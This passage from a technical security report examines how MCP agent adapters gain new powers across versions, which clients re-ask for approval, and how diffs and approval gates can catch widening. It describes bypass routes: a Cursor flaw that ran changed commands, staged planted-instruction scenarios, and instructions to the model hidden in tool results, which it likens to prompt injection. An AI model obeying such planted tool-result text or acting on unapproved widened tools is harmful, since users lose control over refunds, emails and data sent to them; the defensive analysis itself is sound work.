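The studies also don't separate regenerated adapters from handwritten ones. Mastouri and colleagues found that few official adapters come from OpenAPI specifications, so the figures for MCP servers probably describe mostly handwritten code. Regenerated adapters could widen permissions more often if nobody filters out new endpoints, or less often if companies review generated code more carefully than other code.

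Existing data would allow a partial test. A researcher could run the same generator on each successive specification in the 3,075 API histories that Serbout and Pautasso analysed, then apply the pilot study's schema comparison to the resulting tools. This would show how much an unfiltered adapter widens at each regeneration, but not which of those adapters a developer would have published or what a user had approved.

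Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, published a larger collection of 284,845 tool records, many with input schemas, from servers they contacted directly and from an online directory. It is a single snapshot from June 2026, so it doesn't yet show how tools change, but the researchers plan to keep successive versions in future releases. They could contact only servers that needed no credentials or local setup, so their data for adapters that hold a user's token comes only from the directory.

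## Tests of what clients do when an approved tool changes

When a new release changes a tool that a user has approved, the client determines whether the approval still applies. It can detect changes only to what it recorded when the user approved the tool.

### What an approval attaches to

A client can attach an approval to a tool's name, to the settings-file entry that starts or locates the server, to a package version, or to a hash of the tool's definition (a short fingerprint that changes when the definition does). The table shows what happens to each kind of approval after each of three changes to the invented invoicing adapter. "Lapses" means the client must ask for approval again.

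| The approval attaches to | A new release adds `callback_url` | The same release restarts and reads an API specification that now has `callback_url` | The service starts to email customers on `get_invoice` |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tool's name | stands | stands | stands |
| a configuration entry with no version number | stands | stands | stands |
| the package version | lapses | stands | stands |
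| a hash of the full definition | lapses | lapses | stands |

Unless the user approved the whole server, a client that records approvals by name stops `refund_invoice`, because that name is new. But two tools may share a name. Under the Model Context Protocol, names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so a client connected to two servers may find a `search` tool on each. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to the tool's name, but advises against using the name that the server reports for itself, since two servers can report the same one. A client that ignored this advice could apply the approval of one server's `search` to the other's.

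A configuration entry contains a launch command for a local server or a web address for a hosted one. In 2025 the code editor Cursor had a flaw, CVE-2025-54136, that left an entry approved after it changed. Someone who could edit a project's shared settings file could wait until a colleague approved a harmless entry, then replace its command. Cursor ran the new command without requiring new approval. Version 1.3 fixed the flaw by requiring approval again whenever an entry changes.

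That fix doesn't help if the entry stays the same but the package behind it changes. *Pin your MCP server versions*, a blog post by the software vendor Archestra, points out that most introductory guides launch a server by package name alone, so a new release can run under the old entry. The remedy is to put an exact version in the command, or a hash of the whole image if the server runs in Docker, which packages a program with the software it needs.

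Pinning a package to an exact version does not prevent every change. The package may install newer versions of its supporting packages, which a Docker image would have kept unchanged. A server that builds its tools from the API specification at startup can offer new tools without a new release. Users of a hosted server have no package to pin, and the operator can replace the code behind the same address at any time.

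A hash of the tool definition changes when `callback_url` is added by either route, but only if the hash covers the input schema. It also changes when a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the definition.

### The September 2026 client survey

Ameur and colleagues tested how eight products respond when an approved tool's input schema widens. Their test server had a tool called `read_file`. During a session, the server removed a sandbox restriction from the tool and added an argument called `webhookUrl`, but kept the name and description. It then sent a notice that its tool list had changed. The client fetched the new list and called the tool with a value that only the new schema accepts. A client that required a fresh approval would have held this call back.

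The researchers could run this test on only four of the products, so they relied on source code or documentation for the others. The results describe the versions available on 30 September 2026. An SDK (software development kit) is a library that developers use to build their own clients.

| Product | Evidence | Result when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK 1.31.0 | ran it and read the source | sends the widened call; passes on the new list only if the developer has asked for it |
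| MCP Python SDK 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | ran it and read the source | sends the widened call; passes on the notice only if the developer has written code to receive it |
| Vercel AI SDK 7.0.123 | ran it and read the source | silent by default; an optional check reports that the tool has changed |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2, a security scanner | ran it and read the source | no warning |
| VS Code 1.139.1, agent mode | read the source | the approval survives |
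| Claude Code 2.1.285 | documentation | fetches the new list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | documentation | not determinable |
| Cursor 3.22 | documentation | not determinable |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for a new approval. None checked whether the new schema allowed more than the old one or whether old calls would still work.

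This result is less uniform than it looks, because VS Code and Claude Code are the only two of these products in which a person approves tools. The three SDKs have no approval screen, so developers who build clients with them have to add one, and the scanner only issues warnings. The researchers ran neither VS Code nor Claude Code. The evidence for VS Code is fairly strong, because its source code builds a tool's identifier from the tool's name and stores approvals under that identifier. The evidence for Claude Code is weaker, because it comes from documentation, and a program may do more or less than its documentation describes.

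The SDK results still matter to client developers. Anyone using the TypeScript or Python SDK has to write the code that receives the new tool list, compares it with the old one and suspends the changed tool. Without that code, the client sends the widened call.

Vercel's optional check, `detectToolDrift`, comes closest to what an approval system needs. It reports any change to a tool's definition but doesn't distinguish a change in wording from the addition of a webhook address. The application still has to handle the report.

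The scanner missed the change because it hashed only the tool's description, which the test server had deliberately left unchanged. Hashing the description can catch a planted instruction but not a new argument. The re-approval rule that Ameur and colleagues propose checks only the schema, so it misses changes to the description. Snyk, which now publishes the scanner as agent-scan, removed pinning in version 0.4.6, so newer versions lack even the description check.

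The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor describes how a user approves a tool but not what happens when the tool changes. Cursor's allowlist identifies tools by name, which suggests that an approval would survive a change, but the researchers could not confirm this because Cursor's code is closed. The fix for the 2025 flaw doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns the command that starts a server, not the tools the server offers.

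### What MCP tells a client about a change

A client can re-check an approval only if it learns that something has changed, and MCP's change notice doesn't say what.

Since July 2026, clients receive these notices only on request. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The client opens a long-lived connection with the message `subscriptions/listen` and sets `toolsListChanged` to true.
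2. The server confirms which kinds of notice it will send, leaving out any it doesn't support.
3. When its tools change, the server sends the notice over this connection.

A client that skips the first step gets no notices, because the server must not send any that the client hasn't requested. Even after completing that step, a client may miss a change, because the specification says only that servers "should" send the notice. If the connection to a local server breaks, the client has to subscribe again, since the server keeps no record of the earlier subscription. A careful client would also fetch the list then, in case the tools changed while it was disconnected.

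The July revision adds a lifetime to every tool list, which gives clients a second way to keep up with changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client should refetch an expired list when it next needs it, and a change notice makes the client's stored copy out of date immediately. The protocol's Python SDK stores tool lists by default if the server supplies a lifetime.

The lifetime is a hint, and a server may change its tools before the lifetime ends. A client that checks effective values can then approve a call based on an outdated default. Suppose the client fetches the invoicing adapter's tool list at noon with a lifetime of five minutes, and the operator installs version 2 at 12:01. At 12:02 the agent calls `create_invoice` with only a customer and an amount. In the client's copy of the list, `send_now` defaults to false, so the client allows the call under a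 policy that permits only drafts. Version 2 defaults to true and sends the bill. A change notice would have prevented this if it had arrived before the call. The client can prevent it more reliably by setting `send_now` to `false` in the call itself, so that neither version has to fill in the value.

Pagination also complicates comparing old and new tool lists. A server can split a long list into pages, each with its own lifetime, and Model Context Protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the tools change between page fetches, the client may see some tools twice and miss others, so it should fetch the whole list from the beginning before comparing it.

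A server may also show different tools to different callers, for example only those the caller's OAuth scopes permit. When a user grants `invoices.write`, `refund_invoice` may appear in the list without a new adapter release. A client would have to store the scopes along with the list to tell this apart from an update.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, sent test messages to 1,000 randomly chosen servers from the official registry. On 24 November they could determine the protocol version for 549 servers, and 72.9% of those responded only to the older protocol. Because the researchers used no credentials, 275 servers rejected their messages, so the 72.9% figure may not apply to servers that guard valuable accounts.

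### Clients that ignore the notice

Some clients have ignored change notices. A user of Cursor's command-line program reported on the company's forum that new tools appeared only after a restart. In the user's test, a server started with one tool. When the agent called it, the server sent a notice and added a second tool, but that tool stayed unavailable for the rest of the session. The user reported the same behaviour in Claude Code. MCProspero's *RFC 001*, a server operator's blog post from March 2026, also says that Claude Code had no code to handle the notices. By September, according to the survey, Claude Code's documentation described a refresh, so Anthropic has probably added one since.

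A client that ignores the notice leaves the agent working from old definitions until the next restart, while the server runs new code. The delay doesn't add an approval step. People who complained about this wanted the new tools sooner. One forum reply described servers that show only a login tool at first and add the rest after the user signs in, which can't work if the client never refreshes its tool list. For such servers, a growing tool list is normal, and a client that asked about each new tool would interrupt every login.

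MCProspero works around unresponsive clients by putting a message to the model in the result of an ordinary tool call. The message depends on the kind of change:

- If only the instructions changed, the model adopts the new ones without the user knowing.
- If there are new tools or arguments but old calls still work, the model mentions them at a natural pause.
- If old calls would fail, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect.

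This scale measures compatibility rather than authority, so a new `callback_url` would get a casual mention, while an upper limit on `amount` could halt the work. The method also relies on the model following instructions in a tool result, the same channel an attacker would use for prompt injection. It may keep an agent working through an update, but it does not replace an approval check in the client.

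### The stalled proposals for tool versions

Two proposals, SEP-1575 and SEP-1766, would have added versioning for individual tools to MCP. Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) are the usual route for major changes to the protocol. SEP-1766 would have required servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for a program that controls traffic between agents and MCP servers.

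MCProspero described both proposals as active in March 2026, and MCP Hangar listed SEP-1766 as open and unmerged on 1 May. Neither appeared in the official index, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, in May or in late November. A proposal needs a sponsor to enter the formal process and, under the official rules, is closed after six months without one. Most likely, neither proposal found a sponsor.

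Clients can detect changes without SEP-1766 by hashing the definitions they receive. With a published hash, everyone would have the same value to compare, so a company could approve a tool once and distribute the approved hash to all its clients. Each client would still have to compute the hash itself, since a dishonest server could publish the old hash alongside a new definition. MCP Hangar's developers have written code to compute and check such hashes without waiting for the proposal.

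### New actions on hosted platforms

Companies often connect agents to outside services through a platform that an administrator controls. The administrator can decide in advance what happens to new tools, which these platforms usually call actions.

In ChatGPT workspaces, administrators can enable all new actions, enable only those that read data, or disable new actions until someone reviews them. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* doesn't specify a default in its instructions for the setting. In a July 2026 version of the page, the choice appeared only after an administrator selected "Custom", so someone who accepted the standard settings would not have seen it. Some apps don't offer the setting, so administrators can control who uses them but not what a new version can do. Cassidy, another platform for company agents, offers the same three options.

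Whether new actions are on by default can depend on the customer's plan. OpenAI recently moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app. The combined actions are off by default for the Enterprise and Edu plans and on by default for the Business plan. They may also need broader Google scopes, which the customer's Google administrator has to authorise. A Business customer can therefore have the new actions switched on in ChatGPT while Google still blocks them, and the Google administrator may be the first person to make a decision about them.

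OpenAI treats a provider's scopes and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks, so granting a scope doesn't enable a new action. This separation matters most for Microsoft apps. The permissions list an administrator reviews for Outlook or Teams can include actions marked "Upcoming", which don't exist yet. An administrator who accepts the whole request consents to these actions in advance on Microsoft's side, so only ChatGPT's action settings can block them when they arrive.

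Two reasonable settings can together let a new action run without anyone being asked for approval. Suppose an administrator sets new read actions to be enabled automatically and also lets ChatGPT read app data without asking. If the invoicing provider then adds an action that exports the whole customer list, and ChatGPT classes it as a read action, an agent can use it immediately. With Workspace Agents, which employees build for recurring tasks, the person who builds the agent instead chooses its actions and decides when it must ask for approval.

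Custom MCP servers get closer scrutiny in ChatGPT. Boomi, which sells software for connecting business systems, tells its customers that new actions on an updated server become available only after someone presses a refresh button, reviews the changes and approves them. When this feature was in beta, new actions were off by default, and the administrator saw changes to existing actions as a comparison with the old version. In their September survey, Ameur and colleagues neither observed such a review nor found one documented for any of the eight products. The comparison is shown to the administrator, so employees whose agents use the tool may first learn of a new action when ChatGPT asks permission to use it.

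On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owners can restrict what a connected service does, for example by allowing it to read email but not send any. Individual users can't override these restrictions, and permissions for particular roles can narrow the organisation's policy but not widen it. Whether a restriction covers a new action depends on its form. A rule against all write actions would cover a refund tool added next month, if Claude correctly classifies it as a write action, but a list of blocked tools would not.

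Claude also picks up changes automatically. Zapier, which connects thousands of applications, tells users that Claude refreshes its tool list within a few hours, that ChatGPT needs a manual refresh, and that Slack's assistant may keep an old list for up to 24 hours. Zapier presents the delay as a problem to work around because its customers want their new tools to appear. ChatGPT's manual refresh is safer for an administrator who wants to review changes first, but it holds back only changes to the tool definitions. The service behind them can still change without a refresh.

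## Tests of methods for comparing two adapter versions

Someone who has both versions of an adapter can compare their tool definitions, underlying API specifications, permissions, code or recorded behaviour. Ameur and colleagues tested several ways of comparing tool definitions on changes with known effects. Evidence on the other methods comes mostly from documentation and older research on software packages.

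### Hashing the definition or the schema

A client that pins a tool compares the hash of the approved definition with the hash of each new one, which shows only whether the definition has changed.

The order of properties in a JSON object has no meaning, but it affects the hash of the raw text. If the old adapter lists `customer` before `amount` and the regenerated one lists `amount` first, a client that compares these hashes reports a change. Sorting the properties before hashing prevents this false alarm.

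A hash of the whole definition and a hash of the schema alone both detect any change to arguments or declared defaults, but only the whole-definition hash detects a rewritten description. Neither detects a change that doesn't alter the definition.

A client that has kept only the hash of a tool's old definition can't show the user what changed. Version 2 of the invented `create_invoice` tool adds `callback_url` and changes the default of `send_now`, but the client can detect only that the hash is different. It needs the old definition to explain either change.

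### oasdiff as a permission check

oasdiff takes two OpenAPI specifications as input. According to the instructions that Tufin, a network security company, published for it, the `diff` command lists every difference, `changelog` lists the important ones in readable form, and `breaking` lists those that could make existing programs fail. The project's own description, oasdiff (2026), gives the detection of breaking changes as its ultimate objective.

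The program can still recognise most changes that matter for permissions. The documentation of its classification code, pkg.go.dev's *checker* (2026), lists a separate check for each of these changes to the invoicing API:

| Change in the specification | oasdiff's check |
|---|---|
| New refund endpoint | `endpoint-added` |
| New optional property `callback_url` | `new-optional-request-property` |
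| New default for `send_now` | `request-property-default-value-changed` |
| An operation requires an additional scope | `api-security-scope-added` |

Each check has a severity level, and the standard compatibility test reports only warnings and errors. The documentation lists the checks but not their levels. In *Info*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, the user dublintech asked how the levels work, and a reply recommended running the program to see them.

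SecurityScorecard rates the cybersecurity of other companies, and its customers use its API to monitor their suppliers. It publishes an API changelog generated with the program oasdiff. In the *Changelog* (2026), the entry for 1 October lists 39 added endpoints, including ones that delete or offboard suppliers in bulk, and labels them all non-breaking. An introductory note also classes new optional fields as non-breaking and tells callers they can ignore such additions until they want them. A developer who writes an adapter by hand can ignore them, but an unfiltered generator would turn the bulk deletion endpoint into a tool on its next run. The entries for 2 October do carry warning signs, because the company had removed five of the 39 endpoints.

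The levels for scopes and changed defaults are less clear, so a developer has to check them in the release they use. Other guidance leans towards treating both as breaking. API Evangelist's *What counts as a breaking change?* (2026) includes changed defaults. In pb33f's *Configuring breaking changes*, a sample configuration for a competing program always flags added scopes.

oasdiff accepts a file of custom severity levels, so a team could make it report all four changes in the table as errors. Products that use the standard levels won't do this. CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, runs oasdiff whenever a developer changes a specification and by default ignores findings below the warning level. At the level SecurityScorecard's changelog implies, a new refund endpoint would produce no comment.

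Some differences, such as a changed server address, appear only in the full diff. pkg.go.dev's *diff* (2025) documents a field for changes to the server list, but the checks listed in February 2026 include none for a changed address. AutoMCP sends its requests and credential to an address from that list. A reviewer who wants to see such a change needs the default YAML output, because Tufin warns that the text and HTML reports are partial.

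By August 2026, oasdiff's rules also recorded how each change affects the set of accepted values. A developer could build a permission check from the rules for changes that enlarge this set in requests. The check would miss anything the provider leaves out of the specification and flag endpoints that the adapter's own filter excludes.

### Schema inclusion on changes with known answers

Ameur and colleagues' re-approval rule checks for new effective values of authority-bearing arguments. To measure its errors, they needed changes whose right answer they knew for certain.

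1. They generated pairs of schemas that allow only a small number of values, using 15 kinds of edit.
2. For each pair, they listed a finite collection of documents that contains an example of any possible widening.
3. They tried every document against both schemas and worked out its effective values, which showed whether the change was a widening.

The researchers started with 926 changes and discarded the 326 that needed more than 150,000 documents, so the benchmark has too few large schemas. Of the remaining 600 changes, 330 widened what the agent could do and 270 did not. Both results for the researchers' rule are for its mode without labels.

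| Rule | Widenings missed (of 330) | Other changes flagged (of 270) |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning: flag any change | 0 | 270 |
| Compatibility: flag a change only if an old call fails | 272 | not reported |
| Plain inclusion: flag a change only if a new call was invalid before | 27 | not reported |
| Ameur and colleagues' rule, earlier version | 27 | not reported |
| Ameur and colleagues' rule, corrected | 0 | 123 |

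The compatibility rule missed 82% of the widenings, as expected from the theory. Plain inclusion does much better, but it ignores effective values. For example, if a provider removes a default, the same calls remain valid, but the service can now choose the value.

The errors in the earlier version of the researchers' rule had two causes. In 24 cases, a required argument or one with a default had disappeared from a schema that rejects undeclared fields. For example, if the provider removes a required `account` argument from `create_invoice`, the agent can specify less than before, but the service now chooses the account. In the other three cases, the old schema accepted undeclared fields of only one type, and the new schema declared a field that allowed values of another type.

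After correcting both faults, the researchers generated a second set of changes, 333 of which were widenings. The corrected rule missed none, while the earlier version missed 33 and plain inclusion missed 17. This is limited evidence for the corrected rule, because the same generator produced both sets and might leave out the same kinds of change each time.

The corrected rule also flagged 46% of the changes that widened nothing, partly because it flags every change to a schema that had constraints between arguments. The 600 changes included 135 of these. The rate depends on the artificial mix of edits, so it doesn't predict how many needless questions users would get from real updates.

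### Errors in the inclusion checker

The rule uses jsonsubschema to check whether one set of values contains another. Suppose version 1 of `create_invoice` had accepted only `false` for `send_now`, and version 2 also accepted `true`. jsonsubschema would wrongly report that the new values are a subset of the old ones, and the agent could start sending bills without a fresh approval. The program made this mistake on 4 of the researchers' 17 probes.

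They added two safeguards and tested them on 600 pairs of schemas. In 314 pairs, the correct answer was that the first schema did not fit inside the second.

| Checker | Wrong "yes" answers (of 314) |
|---|---|
| jsonsubschema alone | 37 |
| with true/false values rewritten as explicit lists | 9 |
| with a random search for counterexamples as well | 0 |

The random search tries up to 60 documents in two seconds. Six of the 314 pairs involved if-then conditions, and without the search the checker got all six wrong. But the benchmark's schemas allow so few values that random search is easy. On the real releases in the pilot study, the search ran 467 times and never overturned an answer. Either the checker was right each time or the search failed to find its mistakes.

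Ameur and colleagues also audited the 553 real schema changes that their rule let through without labels. They generated 55,003 calls from the new schemas, and the old schemas accepted every one. This is reassuring, but the audit originally missed arguments that disappear, as the rule did. The benchmark revealed the fault because it computed the correct answers independently of the checker.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The median decision took 22 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.5 seconds, and a client makes one decision for each changed schema.

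Inclusion checkers can also produce confusing results when developers use them to test compatibility. In openapi-diff's *Adding non-required property is considered a breaking change*, a user reports that the tool flagged a new optional property, probably because the old object accepted undeclared fields, so a caller could already have sent any value under that name, while the new schema allows only text. The result is logically correct but surprising to a developer who thinks of the property as an addition.

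### Six real updates and six staged scenarios

Ameur and colleagues then applied the rules to six real compatible updates they had confirmed by hand as widenings. Desktop Commander gained `shell` in one and `isUrl` in another. Firecrawl's adapter gained `webhookUrl`, GitLab's gained `target_project_id`, and the adapter for Sentry, an error-tracking service, gained `regionUrl`. In the adapter for Notion, a note-taking service, an object began to accept undeclared fields. The compatibility rule allowed all six updates, while pinning and the researchers' rule each blocked them all. The researchers used saved tool lists and didn't run the servers.

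The tests also included six staged changes to an invented reporting server. A scripted program replaced the language model and always obeyed a planted instruction, so the results show what each rule lets through but not how often a real model would obey. "Harmful effect" means the unwanted action took place.

| Change | Compatibility | Pinning | Rule without labels | Rule with reviewed labels | Rule with labels guessed from names |
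|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More destinations allowed | harmful effect | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Widening split across two releases | harmful effect | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Undeclared field used after an object opens | harmful effect | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| More values allowed for `env` | harmful effect | stopped | stopped | stopped | harmful effect |
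| Harmless new argument | no question | question | question | no question | no question |
| New behaviour, same schema | harmful effect | harmful effect | harmful effect | harmful effect | harmful effect |

`env` selects the environment in which the server deploys software. The program that guesses labels treated this argument as harmless because nothing in its name suggests authority. A person reviewing the labels could prevent both this error and the needless question about the argument that was actually harmless, but someone would have to review every tool and keep the labels up to date.

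### Comparing scopes and access policies

The simplest permission comparison lists the scopes that the new token has and the old one lacks. For the invoicing adapter, it lists `invoices.write`. To show what that scope permits, the comparison also needs the provider's old and new definitions of each scope.

Cloud services often use access policies instead, which are lists of rules that allow or deny actions on particular resources. Comparing the text of two policies can be misleading. Suppose an old policy has one rule that allows an adapter to read every folder and a second that denies it access to the payroll folder. Deleting the second rule makes the policy shorter but lets the adapter read the payroll folder.

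Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier solution to this problem, an analyser for Amazon Web Services (AWS) policies that Backes and colleagues presented in 2018. It translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. To compare two policies, the solver looks for a request that the new one allows and the old one doesn't. If no such request exists, the new policy grants no extra access. AWS now offers customers this kind of check in its IAM Access Analyzer.

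This is the containment test an approval system needs, applied to permissions instead of arguments. It works well when a policy states the permissions completely. It doesn't check how the adapter uses them, so it misses any new tool that uses an existing permission.

### Code capabilities and the npm studies

Code capability analysis looks for the kinds of operation a program can perform. Google's Capslock does this for Go packages by tracing function calls, including those that pass through other packages, to operations such as opening a file, using the network or starting another program. A developer can compare the resulting list of capabilities with the previous version's list.

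Researchers have measured how such lists change in npm packages, and their results differ greatly. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) followed the 100 packages that other npm packages depended on most, and all their dependencies, through 2018. Only 27 of 5,042 updates (0.5%) needed more permissions than the previous version.

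Ohm, Pohl and Boes (2023), in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, examined past updates to the 1,000 most depended-upon packages and found new capabilities far more often.

| Update | Needed a new capability |
|---|---|
| Major | 62.5% |
| Minor | 40.2% |
| Patch | 14.7% |

The difference comes mainly from what the researchers counted. Ferreira and colleagues used four permissions: network, filesystem, process and "all". A package needs "all" if it uses features that could get around the other limits, such as running text as code. Ohm and colleagues counted every module built into Node.js, the system that runs these packages, and every global object as a separate capability. If an update starts to use `Buffer`, an object for handling raw bytes, Ohm and colleagues record a new capability, but Ferreira and colleagues record nothing. In 22.4% of major updates, the only additions were global objects.

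Ferreira and colleagues also could not record a widening in a package that already needed "all". These packages made up 33% of the updates, but excluding them raises the rate only to about 0.8%. Their program may have missed a few more widenings, because it assigned "all" unnecessarily to 7 of the 30 packages they checked by hand.

The mix of updates probably matters too. Ferreira and colleagues installed the newest version that each package's stated range allowed, and such ranges commonly allow minor and patch releases but not major ones. Their 0.5% is therefore best compared with the lower rows of the table, though a large gap remains even then.

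Both kinds of list were useful against past attacks on npm packages. Ferreira and colleagues replayed three attacks and contained all of them, because none of the packages had needed any permission before the malicious update. Ohm and colleagues stopped nine of ten attacks. When they divided modules into individual functions, they flagged more ordinary updates but stopped no more attacks.

An agent adapter is a harder case because it already uses the network. A new call to the refund endpoint adds no capability to any of these lists, and neither would the line that copied emails in `postmark-mcp`. To catch such changes, the analysis would have to record the address and endpoint of each request, and sometimes the recipients listed in it. These methods would still help if a regenerated adapter began reading local files or starting programs.

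### Comparing recorded behaviour

A tester can also run the same calls through both versions in a test account and compare the results. For the invoicing adapter, the procedure could look like this:

1. Set up the account with a few invoices and a customer whose mailbox the tester controls.
2. Run a fixed list of calls through the old version. Record the adapter's web requests, the replies, the changes in the account and any emails that arrive.
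3. Restore the account to its original state and repeat the calls with the new version.
4. Ignore details that differ on every run, such as times and invoice numbers, and compare the rest.

The output lists differences in what happened, including effects that no specification mentions. But it covers only the calls that the tester made, and it misses effects that appear too late, such as a reminder that goes out a week after the call. A test account may also suppress real emails and payments, which are often the effects that matter most.

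If the tester runs the two versions side by side after the service has begun sending emails on `get_invoice`, both versions trigger the emails and the recordings match. To find the difference, the tester needs a recording from before the change, ideally made when the user first approves the adapter. Repeating the calls regularly would then reveal new effects even if nobody regenerates the adapter.

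### The invoicing adapter's manifests and their diff

A capability manifest lists everything an adapter version can do. The manifest for version 1 of the invoicing adapter could look like this, with one fact per line. Both versions reject undeclared arguments.

```text
scope        invoices.read
scope        invoices.create
endpoint     list_invoices   GET /invoices
endpoint     get_invoice     GET /invoices/{id}
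endpoint     create_invoice  POST /invoices
argument     get_invoice     id: any string, required
argument     create_invoice  customer: any string, required
argument     create_invoice  amount: any number, required
argument     create_invoice  send_now: true or false, optional
default      create_invoice  send_now = false
destination  create_invoice  the customer, if send_now is true
effect       create_invoice  stores a draft, or sends a bill
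                             if send_now is true
```

This is the manifest for version 2:

```text
scope        invoices.read
scope        invoices.write
endpoint     list_invoices   GET /invoices
endpoint     get_invoice     GET /invoices/{id}
endpoint     create_invoice  POST /invoices
endpoint     refund_invoice  POST /invoices/{id}/refund
argument     get_invoice     id: any string, required
argument     refund_invoice  id: any string, required
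argument     create_invoice  customer: any string, required
argument     create_invoice  amount: any number, required
argument     create_invoice  send_now: true or false, optional
argument     create_invoice  callback_url: any URL, optional
default      create_invoice  send_now = true
destination  get_invoice     the customer
destination  create_invoice  the customer, if send_now is true
destination  create_invoice  the address in callback_url
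effect       get_invoice     emails the customer
effect       create_invoice  stores a draft, or sends a bill
                             if send_now is true
effect       refund_invoice  returns money to the customer
```

To derive the capability diff, a program first finds the nine lines in version 2 that are missing from version 1. The program or a reviewer then determines what each line adds.

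| New line | What it adds |
|---|---|
| scope `invoices.write` | permission for refunds, since the provider's definition covers creation and refunds |
| endpoint `refund_invoice` | a request that the old adapter never sent |
| argument `id` of `refund_invoice` | a choice of any invoice to refund |
| effect of `refund_invoice` | money leaves the account |
| argument `callback_url` | a value that the old tool rejected |
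| destination in `callback_url` | data can go to any web address |
| default `send_now = true` | no new value, but a call that omits the argument now sends a bill |
| destination of `get_invoice` | messages to the customer when the agent reads an invoice |
| effect of `get_invoice` | an email each time the agent reads an invoice |

The refund tool works only because the scope changed too, so a useful diff would present those lines together.

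A program can fill in the manifest's endpoints, arguments and declared defaults from the specification and the generated tools. The scopes come from the token or the authorization request. The effect on `get_invoice` enters the manifest only if someone observes it or the provider announces it. If nobody adds the scopes and this effect, the diff still looks complete.

The nine lines come from five changes. The table shows which methods would catch each one, assuming that the specification lists scopes and the client treats every new tool as a change.

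| Method | Refund tool | `callback_url` | `send_now` default | `invoices.write` | Email on `get_invoice` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole definition | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hash of the schema | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| oasdiff, full diff | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| oasdiff, breaking changes only | no | no | depends on its level | depends on its level | no |
| Ameur and colleagues' rule | yes | yes | yes, by a separate test | no | no |
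| Scope comparison | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Code capability analysis | no | no | no | no | no |
| Behavioural comparison | if a test calls it | if a test uses it | if a test omits `send_now` | if a test tries a refund with both tokens | if the old recording predates the change |
| Provider notice | if announced | if announced | if announced | if announced | if announced |

For this adapter, a full specification diff catches four of the five changes. A separate scope comparison is still worthwhile because many specifications don't declare scopes, and the token may have more scopes than the specification requires. Detecting the fifth change, the email, requires an old recording or a notice from the provider. A notice is easier to check, but the provider will publish one only if it considers the email worth announcing.

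## Requiring approval before a new version runs: designs and human evidence

An approval gate withholds the live credential from a regenerated adapter until a person approves the powers it adds or a policy allows them. Researchers and software vendors have designed several such gates, but few have tested theirs on adapter updates.

### The gate, step by step

An operator could take version 2 of the invented invoicing adapter through a gate like this:

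1. Build the adapter in a sandbox with a dummy token and no route to the live service. Save the API specification, the generator's version, the finished code and the tool list, so that the version people review is the one that later runs.
2. Compare its capability manifest with the manifest of the last approved version. For version 2, the diff has nine new lines.
3. Release the version if the diff adds nothing. A version that only put an upper limit of 10,000 on `amount` would go out at this point.
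4. Otherwise hold the new version and keep the old one running.
5. Show the approver what the agent could newly do.
6. Record the decision for this exact version and these exact scopes.
7. Attach the live credential and release the version. If the adapter then does something the manifest doesn't list, go back to the old version.

The dummy token matters because a package can run its own code during installation and some generators take the service's address from the specification. A build with the live token could leak it before anyone had seen the diff. The comparison in step 2 has to use the last approved version because the approver may have refused the previous release. If version 3 only corrected a spelling mistake in version 2, comparing those two would show only that correction, and the refunds would pass review unnoticed.

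An approver shouldn't have to interpret nine manifest lines. They come down to four statements:

- The agent can refund any invoice.
- The agent can have invoice data sent to any web address.
- A new invoice goes straight to the customer unless the agent asks for a draft.
- The customer gets an email whenever the agent reads an invoice.

Refusing version 2 won't stop the emails, so an approver who objects to them has to switch off `get_invoice` or require confirmation for each call.

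If the approver wants the refunds but not the callback address or the new default, the operator regenerates the adapter without `callback_url` and with `send_now` fixed at false. This is a different version, so it goes through the gate from the start.

Rolling back to version 1 has to include restoring the token's earlier permissions. If the operator restores the old code but leaves a token with `invoices.write` in place, the next version with a refund tool will already have permission to use it. Rolling back also can't recall a bill that a customer has already received.

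### Binding an approval to a version

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which the provider cryptographically signs every tool definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature, then looks up what the user previously approved. It prompts the user again if the version number is higher or if the content has changed under the same number. The client's policy determines how to handle an older version.

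The signed definition can also contain a hash of the API specification behind the tool. This would help when a generator drops constraints, because the API can then change while the tool's schema stays the same. But GitHub's specification has more than a thousand operations, so a hash of the whole file would change whenever GitHub edited any of them, and users of a three-tool adapter would get a prompt each time. Hashing only the parts that concern those three operations would avoid most of these prompts.

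A signature proves who published a definition but not what the code does. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server's code to upload financial documents while the version number stays at 1.0. If the provider does not change the definition or the API specification, the proposed checks do not detect the change. The researchers have published a working demonstration but no measurements of errors or user responses.

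Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a stricter kind of record from MewDesign, a company that uses coding agents to develop its design software. Each approval is a receipt that names the approver, the action, the target, the version and the scope. It is valid only if

- the approver is on a list of trusted people,
- the target and version match the current ones exactly,
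- the action falls within the approved scope, and
- nobody has used the receipt before and it has not expired.

An approval for a test environment doesn't cover production. An adapter's version would need to be identified by a hash of the code, the specification, the generator's version, the tool list and the scopes, because a server that builds its tools at startup can change them without changing its package number. Such a server would have to compute the hash each time it starts and refuse calls if it doesn't match the one in the approval receipt.

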